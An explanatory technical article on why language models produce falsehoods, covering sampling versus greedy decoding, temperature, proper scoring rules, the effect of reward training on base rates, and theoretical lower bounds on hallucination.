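# Sampling falsehoods at base rates compared with choosing the most probable truth

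## Sampling an answer and choosing one

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains both true and false statements, so the model assigns probability to both. A separate procedure then turns these probabilities into words, usually by drawing at random, with more probable words drawn more often. A model can therefore put most of its probability on a true answer and still output a false one.

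Not every falsehood comes from an unlucky draw. A model may rate the false answer highest, or may have almost no relevant information. A better way of drawing the answer could fix an unlucky draw but would not help a model whose top answer is wrong.

Suppose that 70% of the training documents that name the capital of Australia correctly say Canberra, and the other 30% say Sydney. (The mistake is common, but these percentages are invented.) The *base rate of error* for a question is the share of statements about it in the training data that are false, which here is 30%.

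### From a question to a reply

The model processes the question as a string of *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next. From the question, the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, if each city's name is a single token, Canberra scores 0.85 higher than Sydney, and every other token scores far below both, then Canberra is about 2.3 times as probable as Sydney, or 70% against 30%.

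The same text, model and numerical conditions always produce the same probabilities. Any randomness enters during *decoding*, the procedure that turns the probabilities into text. In *sampling*, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs Canberra if the number is below 0.7 and Sydney otherwise. *Greedy decoding* involves no randomness because it takes the most probable token at every step. Hydari and Iqbal therefore think it imprecise to call a model inherently random, since the same model can be used with either procedure.

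The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next token. If the decoder draws Sydney, which is wrong, the model conditions every later token in the reply on that answer and continues as a document that had just named Sydney would.

The 70% and the 30% come from *pretraining*, the first phase of training, in which the model only learns to predict text. The penalty in that phase is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. The model therefore minimizes its expected penalty by giving each continuation the share it has in the data. A *base model*, which has had only pretraining, is thus trained to imitate its data. A perfect base model, sampled without adjusting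 its probabilities, names Sydney in 30% of its replies. Those replies sound as sure as the other 70%, provided that the documents that say Sydney sound no less sure than the rest.

### Temperature

Most decoders that sample also have a setting, the *temperature* T, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Each probability goes to the power 1/T, and dividing by the total makes them add up to one again:

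q_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + …)

Here p_i is the probability that the model gives to option i, and q_i is the chance that the decoder outputs it. Hydari and Iqbal write the same rule as dividing every logit by T before the softmax. The two forms are equivalent because p_i is proportional to e raised to the logit, so raising p_i to the power 1/T divides the logit by T. According to the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), the name "temperature" comes from physics, where temperature controls the randomness of a system in the Boltzmann distribution.

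At T = 1 the rule changes nothing. At T = 0.5 it squares each probability: 0.7 becomes 0.49, 0.3 becomes 0.09, and Sydney's share falls to 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%. As T approaches zero Sydney all but disappears. (T = 0 itself would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the value usually just switches to greedy decoding.)

If the shares are swapped, so that 70% of the documents give Sydney as the answer, the *mode* (the most probable answer in the distribution) is false. Choosing the mode then always gives the false answer, while sampling gives the true one 30% of the time.

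| Temperature | False replies when 30% of documents are false | False replies when 70% of documents are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to give the answer that most documents assert, which helps only if that answer is right. When most documents repeat a myth, a low temperature turns a frequent error into a nearly certain one.

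Temperature acts on tokens, not whole answers, so lowering it can favour a false answer. Suppose the 70% of documents that favour Canberra split evenly among three ways of opening the reply, at 23.3% each, while all the Sydney documents open in one way, at 30%. Greedy decoding then picks Sydney, even though true answers hold 70% of the probability. At T = 0.5, Sydney's share rises from 30% to about 35.5%. Researchers call this surface-form competition. One way around this is majority voting, which means sampling many replies and keeping the most common answer, however it is worded.

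The T = 1 row is close to how many real systems run. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* gives 1.0 as the default and recommends 0.0 for coding and mathematics and 1.3 for general conversation. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also gives 1.0 as the default and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance. Some developers no longer let customers change the temperature. Google ignores any temperature a customer sets, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error for any value but the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). All of these products have gone through *post-training*, later training by examples or rewards that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training changes the probabilities themselves, so running at T = 1 doesn't imply that these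 products name Sydney 30% of the time.

### Matching and maximising

In research on decision-making, *probability matching*, or *matching*, means giving each answer as often as its estimated probability of being correct. Someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct gives it 70% of the time. *Maximising* means always giving the most likely answer. If we treat the model's probabilities as estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct, sampling at T = 1 is matching and greedy decoding is maximising.

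Temperature moves a decoder between the two, and *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (2023) makes the connection exact. Write P for the model's distribution and π for the distribution that the decoder draws from. Temperature sampling, for T between 0 and 1, amounts to choosing the π that minimises

T · D(π‖P) + (1 − T) · H(π, P)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when π equals P. H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when π puts all its probability on the mode of P. At T = 1 only D counts, so the decoder samples each answer with its probability under P. At T = 0 only H counts, so the decoder chooses the most probable answer. For T between 0 and 1, both terms count and the decoder's behaviour falls between these two.

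What does matching cost? Imagine a thousand questions on each of which a model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to a rival. Suppose that the favoured answer is right on 700 of them and the rival on the other 300. Maximising gets 700 right. Matching gets 70% of the 700 and 30% of the 300, which makes 580. Matching loses because a random departure from the favourite is more often a mistake than a rescue. (People in laboratory guessing games often match anyway.)

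The model in that example has good *calibration*, which means that answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Confidence of 70% is a reason to add "probably", or perhaps to abstain (decline to answer) if a mistake would have serious consequences. If the model does answer, neither its calibration nor its 70% confidence is a reason to give the less likely answer 30% of the time.

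### What people write, what is true and what to answer

So far the 70% has meant both the share of documents that say Canberra and the model's confidence that Canberra is correct. These are different quantities, and much of the confusion about falsehood in language models comes from treating them as the same. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three things that a model's output probabilities could stand for.

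The *source distribution* is the distribution that generated the training data, which reflects how often people write each thing. The *target distribution* is the one we want to know, here the probability that each claim is true or that each event happens. *Response prediction* is the task of returning one answer, and the best policy is to put all the probability on the answer most likely to be correct.

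Their example is a coin biased towards heads, which it lands on, say, 60% of the time. A model that completes a sentence about a toss reproduces how people write about coins, so its probability of writing "heads" may not be 60%. Wagner and Abend cite work in which models favour heads even when the prompt calls the coin fair. If somebody asks for a prediction of an unseen toss, the rational reply is always heads. If somebody asks how the coin behaves, the right reply is "60% heads", which is a statement about probabilities. Each of these behaviours is correct for some purpose, but the three assign different probabilities to the word "heads".

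The same example shows when text frequency is a reliable guide to the world. If every writer in the training data watched the toss and reported it faithfully, heads would appear in 60% of the reports, and the source distribution would equal the target. If the writers instead always guessed the more likely outcome, heads would appear in all of them. If they mentioned only surprising outcomes, heads would appear in some other share. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green; people seldom write that a banana is yellow.

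For the capital of Australia, the source distribution is 70/30, or 30/70 after the swap. The target distribution is the same in both cases, because Canberra is the capital and a well-informed reader would put its probability near 1. The right response is also Canberra in both cases. Choosing the most frequent answer in the text therefore doesn't always give the right response, so it helps to have a separate term, *best estimate*, for the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability of being true, which may not be the most common answer in the data.

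A model that learned from such documents could do better than reproduce their shares by aggregating the evidence. Suppose ten documents each have an independent 70% chance of being right, and seven say Canberra while three say Sydney. For somebody with no prior leaning, the odds on Canberra are (7/3) to the power 7 − 3, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%, even though only 70% of the documents say Canberra. Wagner and Abend make the general point that if independent judges' mistakes behave like random noise, the share of judges who favour an answer understates the chance that it is correct. This argument depends on independence. When the errors are *coherent*, meaning that one shared belief or consistent rule produces them all, three hundred copies of a myth provide about as much evidence as one. A model would then need other evidence, such as the many documents that place Australia's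 parliament in Canberra without discussing which city is the capital.

Wagner and Abend also give a case where the two kinds of probability differ. Asked whether the Earth is flat or round, a model could reproduce roughly the answers American adults gave in a 2022 survey: 80% round, 10% flat, 10% unsure. If its answers were sampled from that distribution, it would argue for a flat Earth in about a tenth of its conversations, possibly with complete confidence. It could instead reply every time that most people and the scientific evidence agree on a round Earth and that a minority disagrees. The survey shares describe opinion accurately, but sampling from them is a terrible way to answer the question.

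Training and the prompt both affect which of the three a real model's probabilities are closest to. Pretraining moves them toward the source distribution. Training on example replies moves them toward a different source, a collection that people assembled to be helpful. Training by reward scores single replies, so the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring reply, although developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution. With the same model, the probability of "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet" should resemble its frequency in writing, but after a request to name the likeliest next word, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most frequent continuation. So a base model that has learned what answers to quiz questions look like may already put more than 70% on Canberra when the prompt looks like a quiz.

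Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write out its probabilities, as in "Canberra, 95%", to get the target distribution, instead of reading them off its token probabilities. They argue in a position paper for what the numbers should mean. Finding out how good a model's written percentages are requires measurement, and Wagner and Abend concede that biases such as sensitivity to the order of the options can distort them.

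### Two testable claims

The idea that language models utter falsehoods at base rates contains two claims, and either can fail without the other.

If a model samples answers at their base rates, its error rate should track the share of errors in its training data. Researchers can test this by varying the share of false documents on a question and training a model on each mixture. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature T = 1 would err 10% of the time on data with 10% errors, 30% on data with 30%, and 70% on data with 70%. At T = 0.5, the same mixtures would give error rates of about 1%, 15.5% and 84.5%. A model that always chooses the most probable answer would make almost no errors until false documents outnumber true ones, and then it would almost always err. These differences are large enough for an experiment to detect.

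The other claim is that the model has a better estimate than the one it gives. To test this, researchers need another way to get the estimate, such as a written probability or a vote over many samples, and an answer key to check whether that method is right more often than a single sample. The 70/30 case is an easy test because the truth is also the most probable answer, so lowering the temperature recovers it. The 30/70 case is much harder because a vote over samples and greedy decoding both return Sydney. If the model still rates Canberra as more likely to be true, that rating must come from something other than how often each answer occurs.

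## What log loss rewards and what accuracy rewards

A base model's expected log loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the frequencies in its data. On a test that marks one answer per question as right or wrong, the best strategy is to always choose the most probable answer, so a model that is ideal for pretraining can lose marks unnecessarily if it samples its answers. The mathematics behind this comes from weather forecasting.

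### Scoring a forecaster

Scoring schemes for weather forecasts had long given forecasters a reason to announce something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a scheme without that flaw. The forecaster states a probability for each possible outcome. The scheme codes the outcome that occurs as 1 and the others as 0, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between these codes and the stated probabilities. The penalty is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for complete certainty about something that doesn't happen.

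In Brier's example, it rains on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who can't tell the wet occasions from the dry ones does best by announcing a 30% chance of rain every time, for an average score of 0.42, where lower is better. Always announcing 20% scores 0.44. Always announcing "no rain" with certainty scores 0.60, although it is right seven times out of ten. Brier noted with approval that the score encourages an unskilled forecaster to state the long-run frequencies rather than keep naming the most frequent category.

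Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. They trace the idea of proper scoring back at least to I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy first stated the idea clearly in 1956.

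With two outcomes the proof that log loss is strictly proper takes a few lines. Let p be the share of documents that continue with "Canberra" and 1 − p the share that continue with "Sydney", and let q be the probability that the model gives to "Canberra". The penalty is −ln q when the document says Canberra and −ln(1 − q) when it says Sydney, so the expected penalty is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

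and its slope is

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The only minimum is therefore at q = p.

Brier's score charges 2(1 − q)² when the document says Canberra and 2q² when it says Sydney. The expected charge rearranges into two terms:

B(q) = 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q² = 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

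The forecaster controls only 2(q − p)², which is zero when q = p. The remaining term, 2p(1 − p), is the penalty for not knowing which outcome will occur. When p = 0.3, this term equals Brier's 0.42.

Both scores reward matching, but developers train language models with log loss partly because it is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, and not on how the model divided the rest among the other tokens. Among strictly proper rules it is essentially the only local one, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. This uniqueness requires at least three possible outcomes, and a vocabulary has far more. The logarithm also turns products into sums. The probability of a document is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the document's penalty is the sum of the penalties on its tokens. A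 developer who minimises the loss token by token is therefore also fitting the probabilities of complete texts.

### Accuracy and the linear score

Now replace the document with an examiner. A question has two possible answers, and the model has a calibrated probability p that answer A is the correct one. The model outputs A with probability q and B otherwise. The reply is right if A is correct and the model says A, or if B is correct and the model says B, so the expected accuracy is

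pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

This is a straight line in q. If p is above one half the line slopes upwards, and the best q is 1. If p is below one half the best q is 0. With any number of answers, the expected accuracy is the sum of each answer's probability of being correct times the chance that the model gives it:

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

That sum is an average of the p's, weighted by the q's, so it cannot exceed the largest p. It equals the largest p only when all the weight is on the most probable answer, or on answers tied for most probable.

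Statisticians call this quantity the *linear score*. It scores a forecaster by the probability they placed on the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery note its intuitive appeal but show that it is not proper. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) constructs an improper rule by replacing the squared difference in Brier's score with the absolute difference. With two outcomes, this rule is equivalent to the linear score, because the absolute difference between q and the outcome is the chance that an answer sampled with probability q is wrong. Brehmer and Gneiting show in *Properization* (2018) that the best report under this rule is 1 if p is at least one half and 0 otherwise.

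The table shows the three standards side by side for an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct.

| Probability q that the model gives the answer | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected accuracy of a sampled reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.50 | 66% |
| 1 | infinite | 0.60 | 70% |

Raising an answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.2 to accuracy on the 70% of questions where the answer is correct and subtracts 0.2 on the other 30%, so accuracy rises overall. Log loss falls by ln(0.9/0.7), about 0.25, on the 70% but rises by ln(0.3/0.1), about 1.10, on the 30%, so it increases overall. Log loss heavily penalizes taking probability from an outcome that was already unlikely, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

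Leonard Savage's 1971 account of scoring rules gives a geometrical reason for the difference. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this perhaps the best way to think about proper rules. On a graph of expected reward against the forecaster's belief p, each fixed report gives a straight line, and always reporting p itself gives a curve. The rule is strictly proper if this curve bends upwards throughout and the line for each report is tangent to it at the belief equal to that report. A tangent to such a curve lies below it everywhere else, so a forecaster with a belief of 0.6 has a lower expected reward from reporting 0.7 than from reporting 0.6.

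Under the linear score, an honest forecaster with belief p expects to score p² + (1 − p)². This curve bends upwards and, as Brehmer and Gneiting note, matches the Brier score's curve apart from a constant. But the lines for fixed reports aren't tangent to it. The line for a report of 0.7, for example, is 0.3 + 0.4p, which crosses the curve. At a belief of 0.6, the honest report scores 0.52 on average and a report of 0.7 scores 0.54. The average score keeps rising as the report increases to 1.

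Brier's 0.42 is also the error rate of a 70/30 matcher, because an honest forecaster's expected Brier score and a matcher's expected error rate are both 2p(1 − p). With 70/30 probabilities, 0.42 is the best expected Brier score a forecaster can get, but a model can cut its error rate from 0.42 to 0.30 by always giving the more probable answer.

Log loss is still a reasonable way to train a model that will answer questions. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general way to make improper scoring rules proper by replacing each report, before scoring it, with the one that would score best on average if the stated belief were true. Applied to the linear score, this moves all the probability to the mode, so the forecaster is marked right or wrong on the most probable outcome. That marking is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 70% and 99% for the same outcome get the same score. For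 a language model, the replacement is a decoding step that picks the most probable complete answer. A calibrated model already has the information it needs for the highest accuracy, and sampling discards some of it.

Aboulalaâ defends sampling by arguing that if a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts of some kind, a model should write it 45% of the time, because always writing it would over-represent it. This is sound if the aim is text as varied as human writing, and most stories and conversations have many acceptable continuations. It doesn't apply to a question with one right answer, because the person asking gets a single reply and doesn't benefit when others who ask the same question get a representative range of wrong answers.

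### The cost of matching

At 70% confidence, as before, maximising gets 70 of every 100 two-answer questions right and sampling gets 58. The gap for any confidence p of at least one half is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p).

At 50% confidence, maximising and sampling are equally accurate because both answers are equally likely. The gap is widest at 75%, where maximising gets 75 out of 100 questions right and sampling gets 62.5. At 99%, the gap is only about one question in a hundred.

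The maximiser's error rate, e = 1 − p, is the lowest that anyone with the same information can achieve. The matcher's error rate is 2p(1 − p), or 2e(1 − e), which never exceeds 2e, so sampling at most doubles the number of errors. It comes closest to doubling them when the model is nearly certain. At 99% confidence, for example, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.98%.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published the same bound in 1967 for nearest-neighbour classification, in which a program gives a new case the label of the most similar case in its memory. With unlimited cases in memory, the copied label amounts to a random draw from the labels that such cases carry, so the program is a matcher even though nobody designed it to behave at random.

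Sampling still makes at most twice as many errors as maximising when there are more than two answers. A sampler draws the favourite and is correct with probability (1 − e)², so its error rate is at most 1 − (1 − e)², or 2e − e². But the loss in accuracy can be larger than with two answers. If a model gives 50% to one date of birth and spreads the other 50% thinly over hundreds of other dates, maximising gets half of such questions right. Sampling gets about a quarter right, because a draw of any other date is almost never correct.

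### One disputed fact

In the 100 questions, the model's favourite answer had a 70% chance of being correct and was wrong on 30 of them. The capital of Australia is a different case. When 70% of documents say Canberra and 30% say Sydney, the correct answer is Canberra every time. If the matcher samples 100 replies at temperature 1, about 70 are right, not 58, while a maximiser gets all 100 right. The factor-of-two bound fails here because the matcher's roughly 30 errors are more than twice the maximiser's zero.

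The two calculations are ends of one formula. Take 100 different facts, and suppose that on each of them 70% of the documents back one of two answers. Let m be the number of facts on which the majority of documents is right. A maximiser that follows the documents gets m right. A sampler is right 70% of the time on those m facts and 30% of the time on the rest, which comes to

0.7m + 0.3(100 − m) = 30 + 0.4m.

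| Facts on which the majority is right | Right answers, maximising | Right answers, sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 95 | 95 | 68 |
| 70 | 70 | 58 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 38 |

Sampling gets 58 questions in a hundred right only when majorities of 70% are right 70% of the time, that is, when the share of documents is a calibrated probability of truth. If such majorities are nearly always right, as seems likely for capital cities, sampling falls behind by far more than 12 questions in a hundred. On a test made up of popular myths, the majority could be right less than half the time, and sampling would then score higher. How the two methods compare on a real test therefore depends heavily on which questions it includes.

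Log loss is the same whatever m is, because the penalty depends on which text came next, not on whether that text was true. Aboulalaâ writes that the training objective pushes a model towards calibration about which token comes next, which is different from calibration about whether an assertion is true. A model could be perfectly calibrated about tokens and still give a falsehood 70% probability.

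### What reward training does to the base rates

Post-training often replaces log loss with a reward for complete replies. For questions with checkable answers the standard reward is 1 if the reply agrees with the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, as described in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* by Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026). The expected reward is then the expected accuracy, which is the linear score again, and its optimum is to give the answer most likely to be marked correct every time. (Adding a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence gives it a reason to state that confidence accurately, with the same best answer.)

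Real training can stop well short of that optimum. Puri and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B with the right-or-wrong reward on questions from which they had removed some of the necessary information. When they sampled the trained model several times on the same question, 59% of the answers were still distinct from one another.

The penalty that developers commonly add for moving away from the starting model also holds training back. Aboulalaâ writes the combined objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The constant β sets how costly it is to move. The effect on base rates follows from a short derivation. Suppose that only two replies are possible, a true one with reward r_T and a false one with reward r_F. Let a be the starting probability of the true reply and x its probability after training. The objective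 is

x·r_T + (1 − x)·r_F − β [ x ln(x/a) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − a)) ].

Setting the slope with respect to x to zero gives

r_T − r_F = β [ ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(a/(1 − a)) ].

Dividing by β and taking exponentials turns this into a statement about odds:

x/(1 − x) = a/(1 − a) · exp((r_T − r_F)/β)

The objective curves downwards for every x between 0 and 1, so this point is its maximum. Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of truth to falsehood by exp(reward difference / β). With any number of replies, it multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one.

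If the starting odds of a true reply are 7:3, the reward difference is 1 and β = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.39. The odds become 7.39 × 7/3, or about 17.2 to 1, so the share of sampled replies that are false falls from the base rate of 30% to about 5.5%.

| Starting share of true replies | Reward favours the truth by 1 | Reward is equal | Reward favours the falsehood by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
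| 70% | 94.5% | 70% | 24.0% |
| 30% | 76.0% | 30% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 1% | 0.1% |

Every result in this table depends on the starting shares. A reward that raises a common truth from 70% to 94.5% raises a rare one only from 1% to 6.9%. The multiplier on the odds grows very quickly as β shrinks, and at β = 0.1 the same reward difference nearly eliminates a 30% error rate. Even then, the base rates still affect the result, because the new odds are always the old odds times a finite number. For the same reason, a reply that the starting model could never produce stays impossible.

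Lowering the temperature also changes the odds, but it raises them to a power, so it always favours the answer that was already more probable. At T = 0.5, a truth with 30% of the probability falls to 15.5%. A reward difference of 1 in its favour instead raises it from 30% to 76%. Reward training can therefore make a truth more probable than a popular falsehood, provided that the reward is higher for true answers than for false ones.

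The middle column of the table applies when rewards don't favor true replies. If graders can't tell whether a reply is correct, true and false replies earn the same on average, and training leaves the base rate unchanged. If graders believe the popular falsehood, they reward it, and the truth drops from 30% of replies to 5.5%. Graders also score tone. Suppose that being right adds 1 to the reward and sounding confident adds 1.5. A confident falsehood then earns 0.5 more than a hesitant truth, and at β = 0.5 training cuts the odds of the hesitant truth relative to the confident falsehood by a factor of about 2.7.

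Even with an accurate answer key, training doesn't always make the model choose its most probable answer every time. On questions where that answer is right 70% of the time and the model can't tell which times, giving it earns 0.7 on average and giving the rival answer earns 0.3. With β at 0.5, this difference of 0.4 moves a model that splits its answers 70/30 only to about 84/16.

### Limited data, imperfect models and inference about the speaker

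The proof that log loss rewards q = p assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. The claim that a model errs at its corpus's average rate requires a further assumption, that the text before an answer carries no clue about who is writing.

With limited training data, the share of documents that get a fact wrong may be far from the share in writing at large. If 30% of all documents get a fact wrong, a random sample of ten will include five or more wrong ones about 15% of the time. Many facts appear in only one document, where the observed share of errors can only be 0% or 100%. A model also has to assign sensible probabilities to text outside its training data, so its estimates draw on similar contexts and not just on each observed share. Waghmare and Ziegel note that all strictly proper rules have the same optimum with unlimited data but lead to different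 estimates from finite samples. The choice of log loss therefore matters in ways that the proof doesn't cover.

A model of fixed size can't represent every distribution exactly. Suppose it fails to distinguish two equally common questions, one with a 10% base rate of error and one with 50%. It has to give both the same probability of error, and expected log loss is lowest when that probability is the average, 30%. Sampled replies will then contain three times as many errors as the documents on the first question and too few on the second, although the overall error rate will match.

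Imperfect models also produce falsehoods that don't reflect any base rate, because no document contained them. Log loss grows without limit as the model's probability for text that does occur approaches zero, but the penalty for spreading a little probability over text that never occurs is mild. An imperfect model therefore tends to spread probability too widely. Aboulalaâ puts the total probability of implausible tokens at a few per cent per step, typically. At 3% per step, a 500-token reply sampled without adjustment will almost certainly include at least one implausible token. The model then continues from that token, which can lead to a falsehood.

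When models have limitations, a lower log loss does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. In the earlier table, a model that reports 50% has a better log loss than one that reports 90%, but the model that reports 90% gives more correct replies. The two tie on the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel state more generally that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data.

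Whether a model repeats the average error rate depends most on the assumption about the speaker. Log loss rewards matching the distribution of the next token given the text so far, and Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem in this conditional form. The text so far often reveals a lot about the writer. Suppose that half the documents that mention Australia's capital come from careful writers, who get it wrong 10% of the time, and half from careless writers, who get it wrong 50% of the time, so the average error rate is 30%. Suppose also that some feature of style, such as a list of references, appears in 90% of the careful documents and 10% of the careless ones.

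If a passage has the feature, its writer is careful with probability 0.9, so the predicted error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14%. Without the feature, the predicted rate is 46%. A model that uses the feature has an expected log loss of 0.547 on this question, against 0.611 for a model that predicts 30% everywhere, so pretraining directly rewards the inference. A perfect imitator should therefore make fewer errors than the corpus average when it infers a careful speaker, and more when it infers a careless one. Its errors match the average only over prompts that resemble the corpus as a whole, and people don't choose their questions to a model that way.

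Each answer the model gives also changes the inference about who is writing. If the model samples the wrong answer, Sydney, after the careful-looking passage, the probability that the writer is careful falls from 90% to about 64%. The predicted error rate on another question of the same difficulty then rises from 14% to about 24%, whereas a correct answer would have lowered it to about 12%. So even an ideal imitator should produce errors in clusters, because one false statement makes the next more likely.

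Wagner and Abend make a more general version of this argument. They treat each text as the work of an agent with beliefs and aims, and the prompt as evidence about both. With the biased coin, the model's ideal output depends on whether the prompt suggests a writer who saw the toss or one who has to predict it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a way of answering, given the prompt, is proportional to its prior probability times how well it explains the prompt. Worked examples with good answers raise the probability of an agent who answers well. Training can have the same effect. Reward training changes the prior probability of each way of answering, while training on example replies to instructions changes which one the model infers from a given prompt. Wagner and Abend argue from theory and don't measure how strong these effects are in real models.

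Even if it chooses the right speaker to imitate, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't be more accurate than the most accurate writer it imitates. This choice also doesn't correct errors that careful and careless writers share. If both groups repeat a myth 30% of the time, a list of references doesn't help predict whether the next sentence will repeat it, and the ideal prediction stays at 30%.

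## Why models err on clean data and guess when unsure

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a model a *hallucination*, and pretraining produces some hallucinations even when every sentence in the data is true. A model trained without any documents that call Sydney the capital of Australia has little reason to make that mistake. But if the same model is asked for a birthday that its data never mention, it may still reply with a date, which will almost certainly be wrong even though the model didn't copy the mistake from its data.

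### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated language model hallucinates. They deliberately chose an easy setting for the model, in which the world doesn't change, the training data contain no errors, each document states at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. The bound applies to *arbitrary* facts, which can't be worked out from the facts in the training data, such as who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. It doesn't cover a statement such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

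The proof requires an estimate of the *missing mass*, the probability that the next statement contains a fact absent from the training data. Alan Turing found one, which I. J. Good published in 1953: the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. If we set aside one of n training statements at random, its fact is missing from the other n − 1 exactly when it appears only once among all n. So this share equals, on average, the probability that a new statement contains a fact absent from n − 1 earlier ones. When n is large, one more earlier statement barely changes that probability, so the share is a good estimate of the missing mass.

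Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Then about 20% of future birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the data. A calibrated model writes about unseen birthdays as often as people do, so it assigns about 20% of its probability to them. But it can't distinguish each person's right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

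The number of birthdays mentioned only once indicates how many other birthdays the model never saw. It doesn't imply that the model gets those 200 wrong, since it may have memorised all of them.

In its simplest form the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last term accounts for chance in which documents the training set includes. The term before it is negligible for lunches because they have a huge number of false variants. For birthdays it is 300/364, or about 0.82, which is large enough to make the bound useless, so the birthday example needs the sharper theorem below.

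Even a training set that covers much of the web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers deliberately remove duplicates, and that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears once however large the collection grows. In their hypothetical example, half of all posts about lunches are one-offs, and a calibrated model would make up about half of its own lunch posts. Authors and libraries repeat the titles of books and articles in many places, so the bound gives no reason for a model to invent references. Models were notorious for doing so anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

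### Is this output valid?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general bound by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to say whether a given piece of text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, which is all valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Their Corollary 1 links the two tasks:

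err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

Each kind of mistake on the test produces the factor of 2. A false text that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Suppose instead that the model rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 10% of its probability below the threshold. Little of that can be on valid texts, because at most |V| of them are below the threshold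 and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

δ should be small because, if the two shares differed, the model could lower its log loss by scaling every probability above the threshold up or down by the same factor. Pretraining should therefore remove the gap in any model flexible enough to make that adjustment. A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that picks uniformly among all plausible texts meets it.

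A version of the theorem for arbitrary facts allows prompts and lets the model reply "I don't know", which counts as valid. With N training examples, the error rate is at least

share of examples seen once − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

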